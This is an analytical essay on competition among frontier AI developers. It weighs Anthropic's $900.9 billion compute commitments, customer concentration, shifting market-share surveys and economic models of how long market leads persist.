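Anthropic's commitments were $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing and $900.9 billion in an amendment eight days later, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. About half the total falls due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

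The terms vary a good deal by supplier. In the table, details of the three big cloud contracts come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and details of the SpaceX agreements come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Details of two contracts with smaller cloud companies come from a note by the analyst Nick Patience.

| Supplier | Amount | How firm it is |
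|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Same; Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
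| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Depends on financing that nobody has yet found |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may terminate, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

The $900 billion can be read as capacity that Anthropic has secured and its competitors cannot have. This reading fits best for the next year or so, while chips are scarce. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which its prospectus says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer without long contracts would have to buy much more of its computing at those prices. Most of the payments due soon also look firm. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due within twelve months in the 2 November filing depended on unmet conditions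 or came with a right to terminate.

Commitments are much weaker evidence of control when counted over their full term. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, is conditional or terminable, and that some suppliers still need outside financing to buy the chips. A minimum payment to Google also doesn't stop Google from building more capacity for other customers. Competitors have years to order chips for 2035, so a promise to pay for computing that year takes little away from them now.

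The SpaceX agreements are a problem for the reading even in the short term. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the first, the Colossus lease, as a commitment through 2029 when it became public. But a contract that either party can end on 90 days' notice secures only about three months of computing. At full delivery the two agreements would cost $9.3 billion a quarter, close to Anthropic's whole computing bill of $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX trains models that compete with Anthropic's, and from January 2027 it can give notice on the first agreement without breaching it. Cape Fear Advisors point out that much of the replacement capacity is due after that date. SpaceX would lose a very large customer by ending the agreement, but its right to do so gives it real control that a count of chips in use would not measure at all.

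### Owing money to suppliers

The same commitments can be read as a source of dependence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Anthropic's own commitments are more than eighty times that amount.

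Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what it owes over the following year. The share sale in November added about $117 billion, so a default is not close. But after that first year, roughly $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030. This averages about $117 billion a year, well above Anthropic's current revenue, so the company is relying on growth to pay its suppliers.

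Anthropic has so far benefited from having fixed computing bills, because its revenue has grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered. It spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue a year later. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) takes this comparison from the prospectus. If sales fell, the same bills would take up a larger share of revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If it kept to that plan, the $900 billion is cautious by its own forecast, though outsiders can't check that forecast.

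Several suppliers are also Anthropic's lenders or shareholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom can lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on chips that Broadcom supplies. The interest is added to the debt. Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the share sale. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

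The suppliers have reasons not to push Anthropic into trouble. Amazon's contract with Anthropic equals about 19% of the cloud business Amazon has signed but not yet delivered, and Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic that would lose value. A supplier's power over Anthropic is likely to be greatest if growth slows and Anthropic has to ask for more time or credit.

### A few heavy spenders

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, can see what its business customers spend on AI. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the median firm overall spent $16.32.

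These few customers could dictate terms only if at least some of them were individually large, and 1% of a big customer base may still be hundreds of firms. Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over the twelve months to September. Even if those 250 had supplied all its revenue, the average one would have supplied only 0.4%. One or two could be far larger than average, but there is no sign here of a buyer as important to Anthropic as Microsoft is to CoreWeave.

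The more serious limit on the sellers' power is that their heavy spenders resemble one another. Kharazian describes the top 1% as "highly correlated", mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A fall in venture funding could lead many of them to cut spending in the same month, even if none of them negotiated with the sellers. Engineering teams also accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. This evidence is mainly about how durable the sellers' power is. A developer could have a strong bargaining position with each customer and still lose much of its revenue in one downturn, while it still owed its computing bills.

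Ramp's figures exclude consumers and businesses that don't use Ramp. If start-ups are more common among Ramp's customers than in the economy, the true concentration may be lower.

### Why a large share is not market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices well above cost without losing too many customers to be worth it. Economists once inferred it directly from concentration. A standard textbook model, named after the French economist Cournot, shows both why that is tempting and why it fails. In the model, firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's margin depends on its market share s and on the elasticity of demand ε, the percentage by which sales in the whole market fall when the price rises by 1%:

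(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = s ÷ ε

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Two equal firms each have a share of 0.5, so the HHI is 0.5, but markets with that HHI can have different margins. The margin is half of the price if ε is 1 and a tenth if ε is 5. If the two firms instead compete on price, sell identical products and have spare capacity, each will undercut the other until the margin disappears.

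In the research Akimitsu reviews, Berry and colleagues warned in 2019 against inferring market power from concentration, and called for studies of particular industries instead. The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that between 1990 and 2014, concentration in the United States rose when measured nationally but fell when measured locally.

Margins indicate market power more directly than shares do, but company accounts don't measure them cleanly. A company with high fixed costs needs a large margin on each sale just to break even, so a large margin doesn't necessarily show market power. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That leaves a margin of 85%, yet Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months because it also had to pay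 for research, training and staff. Syverson, another economist in Akimitsu's review, stresses that markup estimates from accounting data rest on strong assumptions.

Falling prices are some evidence against strong market power. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. In Ramp's data, the average price of a million tokens, the units of text that models process, fell by 21% in a month. Falling costs or customers switching to cheaper models could explain part of that drop.

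The behaviour of Anthropic's customers suggests the opposite. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude, Anthropic's model, said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Yet Anthropic's prospectus implies that existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Customers who spend more despite worse service may feel they have no good substitute, which would be better evidence of market power than any revenue share. They may also be starting to look elsewhere. In October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI, though one month is too short to show whether they are switching.

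## Repeated surveys: how quickly the leaders change

Several firms have tracked AI developers' market shares for a year or more. In most of their figures, OpenAI's lead has shrunk or disappeared. Anthropic has gained most among businesses and Google among consumers. The firms disagree about who is ahead now and whether or when the lead changed hands.

### Surveys by investors

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates how businesses divide their spending on model APIs. An API is the interface through which a company's own software calls a model, so the estimates leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. For the report *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American executives and technical leaders in November 2025 about the share of their AI work that went to each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each company's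 applications and checked them against published financial figures where they could. The mid-2025 row below comes from heise online's *Changing of the guard* (2025) and the last row from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).

| Share of API spending | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 31% |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 23% |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 12% |
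| Autumn 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 5% |

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ranked OpenAI first, with about 56% of companies' spending on models, twice Menlo's figure for OpenAI in late 2025. Like Menlo, a16z had invested in the company it ranked first. According to The Decoder, a16z polled 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

Differences between the samples could explain much of the gap without any bias. Menlo's weighting includes start-ups as well as large companies, while a16z polled only large corporations. Start-ups that sell coding tools buy a lot of model access, and Tully and colleagues credited Anthropic with 54% of the coding market.

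The direction of change is easier to trust, because a16z reported against its own interest that Anthropic had gained more than any other frontier lab since May 2025. SaaStr (2026) cites a third survey, of about 500 respondents, by Enterprise Technology Research. In March 2026, 56% of companies in that survey used OpenAI's models and 48% used Anthropic's, so OpenAI's lead had shrunk from 41 points to 8 in a year.

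### A crossover that moved by a month

Ramp, the card and payments company, counts customers instead of dollars. It treats a business as an Anthropic customer in any month the business pays Anthropic anything, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions. The current index covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Ramp, 2026).

VentureBeat (2026) traced the original series from June 2023, when 0.03% of these businesses paid Anthropic, to April 2026, when 34.4% did. OpenAI had 32.3% that month, and Ramp announced that Anthropic had passed it for the first time. By October, Kharazian put Anthropic at 44.8% and OpenAI at 40.6%. SpaceXAI, which Ramp used to list as xAI, had risen 2.2 points in one month to 6.3%.

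Ramp changed its method before the next monthly update, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which gave OpenAI 39.5% for May, down 0.1 points, and Anthropic 41%, up 2.5 points. If both changes use the new method, the April figures become 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic. On that basis OpenAI was still ahead in April, when Ramp had originally reported that it had lost the lead, although Ramp described Anthropic as "remaining the leader" in May. The new method added about seven points to OpenAI's April figure and four to Anthropic's, which are large changes compared with the original gap of two points.

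Later revisions have been small. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gave 43.8% and 39.8% for August, and the index page later showed 43.5% and 39.5%. Anthropic's October lead of 4.2 points is much larger than these revisions, but another change of method could still remove it.

The sample is also unusual. Ramp says its customers are "high-growth and tech-forward" compared with other American firms, though less than 10% are software start-ups. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, in which 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. Ramp's figure for April, about the same time, was 50.6%. Some of the gap comes from the different questions, since a firm can pay for AI without using it in a given two weeks. But the gap is too wide to treat 44.8% as a share of all American businesses.

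An OpenAI spokesperson objected to Ramp's data in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, saying that the company's large corporate customers don't pay by credit card. This objection only partly holds, because Ramp also counts invoices, which make up most of its payment volume. Kitson (2026) points out in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Ramp does miss companies that pay through other systems. Large corporations may be over-represented among them.

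The lead has changed more often in another sample than in Ramp's monthly series, where it changed only once. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on card payments through a different company, reports that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July, so Anthropic must have led before and lost the lead.

Anthropic also didn't need to take OpenAI's customers to pass it. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those buying AI, must have paid both. Kharazian (2026) had put the overlap at 16% in February, using the older method, and at 8% a year before that. A business that already pays both can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract, so an adoption rate could stay the same while most of the money moved.

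### Fewer than half the users, four-fifths of the sessions

Estimates of consumer use differ much more. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps and websites, reported in June that ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users had fallen below 50% in March. The share was 46.4% by the end of May, according to Digital Today (2026). Yet the marketing agency Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). In October, ChatGPT received 56.6% of visits to chatbot websites, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

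| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users, app and web, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Sessions, app and web, September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Website visits only, October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |

Sensor Tower counts each person once per service, while Graphite counts every session. If one person opens ChatGPT eight times in a month and Gemini once, ChatGPT has 50% of the users by Sensor Tower's count but 89% of the sessions by Graphite's.

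ChatGPT's share also depends on which services are counted. Graphite covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. It leaves out Microsoft's Copilot, which 17% of American adults say they use, and Meta AI, which 14% use, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). These omissions raise ChatGPT's share, but not by enough to explain the gap. Even if Sensor Tower counted only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, ChatGPT's share of users would rise only to 55% (46.4 ÷ 84.4).

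How heavily people use each service explains more. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimates of about 215 minutes of use a month per ChatGPT user, 100 per Gemini user and 120 per Claude user. Digital Today reports 1.1 billion users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Multiplying users by minutes gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend on the three.

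The remaining ten points probably come from phones. Graphite and Momentic both use data from Similarweb, a traffic-measurement company, so most of the difference between 81% and 57% must come from mobile apps. Graphite's earlier study, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, found that 83% of AI use worldwide took place in apps. A website visit ends only after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session lasts only as long as the app is open and in use, so someone who checks an answer three times in twenty minutes could register as three app sessions but one website visit. Graphite had no independent data to check the app figures against, and its chief executive discloses a financial interest in showing that AI use is large.

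Sensor Tower's measure is the better guide to how many people OpenAI could reach by changing ChatGPT's answers, and Graphite's is the better guide to how habitually they use it. ChatGPT still leads on both measures, so the consumer market has had no change of leader, though the lead has narrowed. Sensor Tower's figure was 65.3% in December 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). Graphite's was 89.4% at the end of 2025, and some of its later fall may come from adding DeepSeek to the comparison. The fall in ChatGPT's share of website visits may even have reversed. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts that share at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026, slightly below Momentic's October figure.

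### An index of instability

In 1962 the economists Stephen Hymer and Peter Pashigian proposed a way to put this kind of movement into one number. Their instability index adds up the absolute change in every firm's share between two dates:

I = |change in s₁| + |change in s₂| + … + |change in sₙ|

The index is 0 if no share changes. It reaches its maximum of 200 percentage points if firms that had no sales at the first date make all the sales at the second. Half the index is the part of the market that moved from firms losing share to firms gaining it.

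In Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's market share fell by 23 points between 2023 and late 2025, while Anthropic's rose by 28 and Google's by 14. The other suppliers' combined share fell by 19. These changes add up to 84 points, but that counts each shift twice, as one supplier's gain and another's loss, so at least 42% of the market moved in two years. The figure could be higher because gains and losses among the smaller firms cancel out when they are grouped together.

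From late 2025 to autumn 2026, the same calculation gives 15 points for Anthropic, 4 for OpenAI, 12 for Google and 7 for the rest, a total of 38 in about a year. That is nearly the same annual pace as before, but the earlier changes ended OpenAI's lead, while the later ones widened Anthropic's from 13 points to 24. Because the index ignores direction, it can show as much instability when a leader is pulling away as when a leader is falling behind.

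The HHI also does not show changes of leader. The three named firms contributed 2,693 points to it in 2023 and 2,770 in late 2025, although the top two had swapped places. Their contribution then rose to 4,067 points by autumn 2026, while the leader stayed the same.

Measurement error inflates the instability index, because the index adds every difference as a positive number, even when the true shares haven't changed. The mid-2025 survey sampled 150 technical leaders (BigDATAwire, *Menlo Ventures Report*, 2025). In a sample that small, the usual margin of error for a 25% share is about seven points either way, and weighting by company size tends to widen it. OpenAI's rise from 25% to 27% later that year could easily be noise. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's 2024 figures, 34% for OpenAI and 24% for Anthropic, which make it possible to calculate the index from one survey to the next. This raises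 the two firms' contribution from 51 points to 55, because OpenAI's small dip to 25% and its recovery to 27% now count separately.

Shorter intervals make this worse. Ramp also tracks how a smaller group of its customers, which it doesn't consider representative, divides spending on tokens. Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% in one week of September to 60.5% four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Including the changes at smaller suppliers, the index is about 19 points for a single month, half of Menlo's total for a year. Yet over October as a whole, Ramp's customers increased their token spending on the two companies at nearly the same rate, so the jump was probably mostly due to which weeks Ramp compared.

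### New order, same names

The leading group has become harder to displace, even as its members changed rank. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been the top three in each of Menlo's estimates since mid-2025, and their combined share rose from 77% then to 88% late that year and 95% in autumn 2026. It is less clear whether they were the top three in 2023, because the other suppliers had 31% between them and one could have been larger than Google or even Anthropic.

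Whether Anthropic counts as a new entrant depends on the source. Menlo already put its share of spending at 12% in 2023, so its later rise in that survey is a change in rank among existing companies. In Ramp's data, almost no businesses were paying Anthropic in June 2023, and it reached first place less than three years later. Entry on that scale makes it hard to argue that the market was closed to newcomers in 2023.

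SpaceXAI is the best candidate for a repeat. The share of businesses paying it rose from 1.5% in July 2025 (Ramp, 2025) to 6.3% in October 2026, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. Much of the evidence is still about small purchases, though, and in the late-October token data SpaceXAI had only 2.2% of spending, down slightly from four weeks earlier. Estimates of its position among consumers differ. Fortune (2026) reports the data firm Apptopia's estimate that Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, had 15.2% of the chatbot app market in January 2026, while Sensor Tower put it below 5% of users in May. SpaceXAI was already one of the five large users of compute at the end of 2025, so its joining the leaders in sales would not increase the number of developers at the frontier.

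Developers outside that group have attracted few American businesses. Ramp's September figures are 0.3% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 0.2% for the French developer Mistral. Businesses can also use such developers' models through platforms that serve many models, and 5.8% of Ramp's AI buyers used such a platform in June. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of the businesses using those platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. So far, these businesses have mostly added cheaper models while keeping the leaders' products.

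Which apps rank in the top three also depends on what is measured. Sensor Tower's three largest assistant apps by time spent in early 2026 were ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which together had nearly 90% of the total. By number of users, Claude replaces DeepSeek. According to Huang, Claude passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads from 1 to 5 March 2026. OpenAI had just made an agreement with the Department of War, and many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. ChatGPT led downloads again from 6 March. A political dispute can move new customers quickly, but ChatGPT remained the larger service.

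A firm can also lose market share without being worse off. Google's share of API spending fell by 12 points in the last year of Menlo's data, while Anthropic's rose by 15. Google owns more than a tenth of Anthropic and rents it chips, so it earns money from the competitor that gained most. A panel that records only whose models customers buy would show Google's loss of share but not what it earns from Anthropic.

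### One change of leader in three years

Menlo's data contain one change of leader in about three years, some time between late 2024 and mid-2025. The obvious estimate is that a lead lasts three years on average. A Poisson process, a standard model for events that happen at random, shows how weak that estimate is. Let μ be the number of changes to expect in three years. A 95% interval includes every value of μ that would make neither "one or more changes" nor "one or fewer changes" rarer than 2.5%. Its two ends solve these equations:

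1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

The average length of a lead is 3 ÷ μ years, so its interval runs from about half a year (3 ÷ 5.57) to about 118 years (3 ÷ 0.0253). These data are therefore consistent with both frequent changes of leader and leads that typically last more than a century.

| Changes of leader | Years observed | 95% interval for the average lead |
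|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.8 years or more, with no upper limit |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 to 118 years |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 to 12 years |
| 10 | 30 | 1.6 to 6.3 years |

One more change of leader would have cut the upper end from 118 years to 12, so missing a brief reversal like the one in Slash's data would matter. Menlo publishes only once or twice a year, so OpenAI could have regained the lead for a few months and lost it again without the table showing it.

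The calculation assumes that nobody missed a change, that changes happen independently and at a constant average rate, and that the three-year window was not chosen because of what happened in it. The constant rate is the least believable assumption. Anthropic's lead grew from seven points in mid-2025 to 24 points in autumn 2026, so a change ought to be less likely now than it was then. But Kharazian considers the cost of switching between the two companies' models minimal, and a new model or a price cut could make several changes likely within a few months. Dropping the constant-rate assumption would make the interval less reliable, and three years of data are too few to estimate a rate that varies.

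Combining Menlo's figures with Ramp's doesn't help much either. Both record the same event, Anthropic's rise past OpenAI, and counting it twice would narrow the range without adding information. The range becomes useful only with about ten changes in thirty years, as in the last row of the table, and only much older industries have records that long.

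## Industrial history and forecasts: what makes a lead last

Manufacturing has the long records that AI lacks. Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) used data on the 1,000 largest American manufacturers in 1950 and 1972 to test whether some firms stay unusually profitable. Its chapter *The persistence of profits above the norm* found that differences in profitability between firms lasted, although in theory high profits should attract competitors, who push prices down until the leader earns an ordinary return. The firms whose profits stayed high also had large market shares and sold differentiated products, meaning ones that buyers don't treat as interchangeable with a competitor's.

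Most studies from 1974 to 2003 also found that superior performance persists, according to a review by Wiggins and Ruefli that Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008) cite, though more recent results are mixed. The usual method is an autoregression, which predicts a firm's profit this year from its profit last year:

xₜ = α + λxₜ₋₁ + chance

Here x is the firm's profit rate minus the average for all firms, λ is the fraction of last year's excess that carries over, and α is the excess that a lasting advantage adds each year. In the long run the excess settles around α ÷ (1 − λ). Suppose two firms start 20 points above average and λ is 0.5 for both. The first has an α of 0, so its excess shrinks to 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and eventually to zero. The second has an α of 2, so its excess shrinks to 12, 8, 6 and 5 points and levels off at 4. Both look equally dominant in the first year, but telling them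 apart takes many years of accounts, and frontier developers have only a few.

### How long luck alone can keep a leader in place

Market shares are more direct evidence about who leads. Sutton (2007), in *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate*, followed 45 Japanese industries for 23 years. Economists had long been divided between a camp that followed the historian Alfred Chandler in thinking that leadership persists and a "Schumpeterian" camp that thought it was fleeting. Sutton (2004), the working-paper version, points out that neither camp had a standard for what counts as long, so both could cite the same twenty-year lead as support.

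Sutton's standard is a market in which only chance moves the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. When the gap narrows, it is no more likely to keep narrowing than to widen again. Mathematicians call such a process a random walk, and leads in a random walk last surprisingly long. If g is the current lead divided by the standard deviation of a year's change in it, the probability that the rival has not caught up after T years is roughly:

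2Φ(g ÷ √T) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead twice the size of a typical year's change (g = 2) has a 68% chance of lasting four years, about a 50% chance of lasting nine and a 31% chance of lasting 25. One in six such leads would last a century, even though neither firm is better than the other.

Sutton used each industry's record of yearly changes to simulate how many leaders would lose their place by chance, then compared that number with how many actually did.

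| Years after the starting date | Leaders overtaken by the second firm, out of 45 | Average in the simulation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

Of the 45 leaders, 34 stayed ahead of their nearest rival for 15 years, slightly more than the roughly 30 expected by chance alone. The totals in the table are within the simulation's range, but with other starting dates they sometimes fell outside it.

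Another of Sutton's tests used the 18 industries in which the top two firms drew level early enough to leave some later years to study. He split those later years in half. If the lead followed a random walk, the firms would have a 50% chance of changing places again in the second half, so about nine industries should have had a change. Only five did, and the probability of five or fewer would be 4.8%. This suggests that some firms pulled ahead because they were better, but the evidence is weak.

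The same benchmark gives a rough idea of how secure Anthropic's lead is. In Menlo Ventures' estimates of spending on model APIs, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI moved by 51 points in the two years to late 2025 and by 11 in the year after that. As a random walk, this implies a standard deviation of about 30 points a year:

√((51² + 11²) ÷ 3) ≈ 30

Anthropic's current lead of 24 points is smaller than the estimated typical yearly swing of 30 points. If the lead changed at random by swings of that size, OpenAI would have an even chance of catching up within about a year and a half, and Anthropic would have a 28% chance of staying ahead for five years. The 30-point estimate may overstate future swings, because it comes from only two changes and mostly reflects a time when the market was tiny. But it shows how much a lead's chance of lasting depends on the size of the swings as well as the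 size of the lead.

### Survivors and the industries they survive in

Data on long-lived firms can make success look more durable than it is, because firms that failed are missing. *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run* checked this by comparing 85 American companies that survived from 1950 to 1999 with 72 that did not. Profits among the firms that disappeared behaved more as competition would predict, but the study found significant persistence in both groups. Studying only survivors therefore exaggerated persistence but did not fully explain it. Some firms that disappear have not failed, since a successful company can be bought by another.

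Whole industries can be missing too. Sutton could use only industries that a Japanese publisher had covered consistently since the mid-1970s, which leaves out any that were too new then or disappeared before 1999. His sample does include English typewriters and black-and-white film. A company could have led either market for the whole period, even though the market no longer mattered much by the end.

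The Japanese industries also differed from AI in that only one merger involved leading firms and no new entrant overtook a leader. AI companies buy one another, as SpaceX bought xAI, and in Ramp's data Anthropic went from almost no business customers to first place in under three years. If AI is still in a stage that these industries had already passed, its leaders may be less secure than theirs were.

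Rapid technical change doesn't by itself determine whether a lead lasts. As technology transformed cash registers, one firm after another took a large share of the market. In photocopiers, an innovative firm that had started third caught up with the leader, and the two then shared first place for about 15 years. In pocket calculators, the top two firms stepped up their innovation and grew while every smaller firm shrank, which looks a lot like OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Sutton saw nothing observable in 1974 that would have let an analyst predict which of these patterns an industry would follow, and warned that any average across industries depends heavily on which ones the researcher includes.

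### How a short lead could grow

Whether AI follows the calculators or the cash registers depends on what a lead does for the company that has it. Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. If two developers each spend $10 billion on a model, training costs $100 per customer for the one with 100 million customers and $500 for the one with 20 million. The larger developer can charge less, or spend the difference on its next model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) includes rising development costs among the reasons that few organisations may end up with the most capable systems. But developers have to pay for training again with every generation of models, so the advantage lasts only as long as the larger developer keeps its customers.

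Revenue also pays for computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its spending on compute was set to double from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters. More compute helps to produce better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue. People often call this a self-reinforcing loop, but it widens a lead only under a further condition. Suppose revenue rises with compute raised to the power β, and each developer spends the same fraction of its revenue on the next round of compute. A leader that starts with twice its rival's compute then has the following advantage:

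| β | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 10.4 times |

With β below 1, the leader keeps growing but the rival catches up. The loop widens the lead only if doubling compute more than doubles revenue, which could happen if customers strongly prefer the best model to one that is nearly as good. In either case, investors can break the loop by funding a trailing developer beyond what it earns from customers.

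Cotra argues that if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead in time would become a large lead in capability. Suppose a company is three months ahead when its AI begins to make research ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. If both companies then continue at the faster pace, the rival is still only three months behind, and in another three months it will reach the leader's current capability. The lead becomes permanent only if research keeps accelerating, or if the leader uses those months to do something that its rival can't undo.

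Switching costs protect a company even after its product stops being the best. A customer that would save $1 million a year with another model, but would have to spend $3 million adapting its software, will stay unless it expects the saving to last more than three years. Long contracts and staff who know one product have a similar effect. This protection looks weak in AI. Ramp's economist considers the cost of switching between OpenAI and Anthropic minimal, and Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. The firms in Mueller's data that stayed highly profitable sold products that buyers did not see as interchangeable. Switching costs also give less protection in a fast-growing market. If spending triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new, and keeping last year's spending does little to help a company win the new spending.

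### What could close the gap

Imitation can protect a leader as well as threaten one. Japanese margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but Sutton found that market shares hardly moved because rivals immediately copied every success. By contrast, when the Asahi brewery introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, other brewers were slow to respond, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second. Fast copying therefore keeps both leaders and followers from gaining on their rivals. In AI, it would make it harder for one company to dominate but would not necessarily change how the companies rank.

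Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put pressure on prices. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind the leaders in quality, and that demand for them might be surging. Cheaper hardware also helps imitators. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the compute for a given training run costs less than half as much after three years. But a developer that quadruples its compute every year will have 64 times as much after three years, at about 29 times the cost. Matching an old model therefore gets cheaper while matching the newest one gets much more expensive, so open-weight models threaten a leader most if customers are content with last year's capabilities.

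Falling prices could also keep a market leader from making much profit. *Will AI Become an Airline?* (Brinkman, 2026), an opinion column, compares AI providers to airlines, which run very complex businesses and pass most of the value on to their customers. The comparison is speculative, but it points to a weakness in the loop from revenue to compute, because a company can keep the largest market share for decades and still not earn enough to outspend its rivals.

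Well-funded entrants don't need revenue from AI to fund frontier development. Meta, for example, is spending heavily to catch up and can pay for it with advertising revenue. Such entrants make it harder for one developer to build a large lead, but most are already very large companies.

Governments can protect a leader as well as stop one outright. Davidson and colleagues count government centralisation of AI development among the forces that could reduce the number of competitors. Even a safety measure could have this effect. Critics cited in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) say that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate the power of frontier labs just as others are trying to catch up. The outcome would depend on which developers had to pause. A pause that applied only to the most capable would give others time to reach them, while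 one that covered everybody would keep the current leaders ahead.

### From a fifth of the world's compute to four-fifths

Epoch AI has worked out how far the growth of the leaders could go. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's illustration starts them at 20% and has their compute quadruple every year while the world total triples, so they grow a third faster than the total. Their share after t years is:

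share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

Epoch calls the illustration naïve, and small changes to the growth rates alter the result a great deal.

| Growth of the two developers, with the world total tripling each year | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 41% | 84% |
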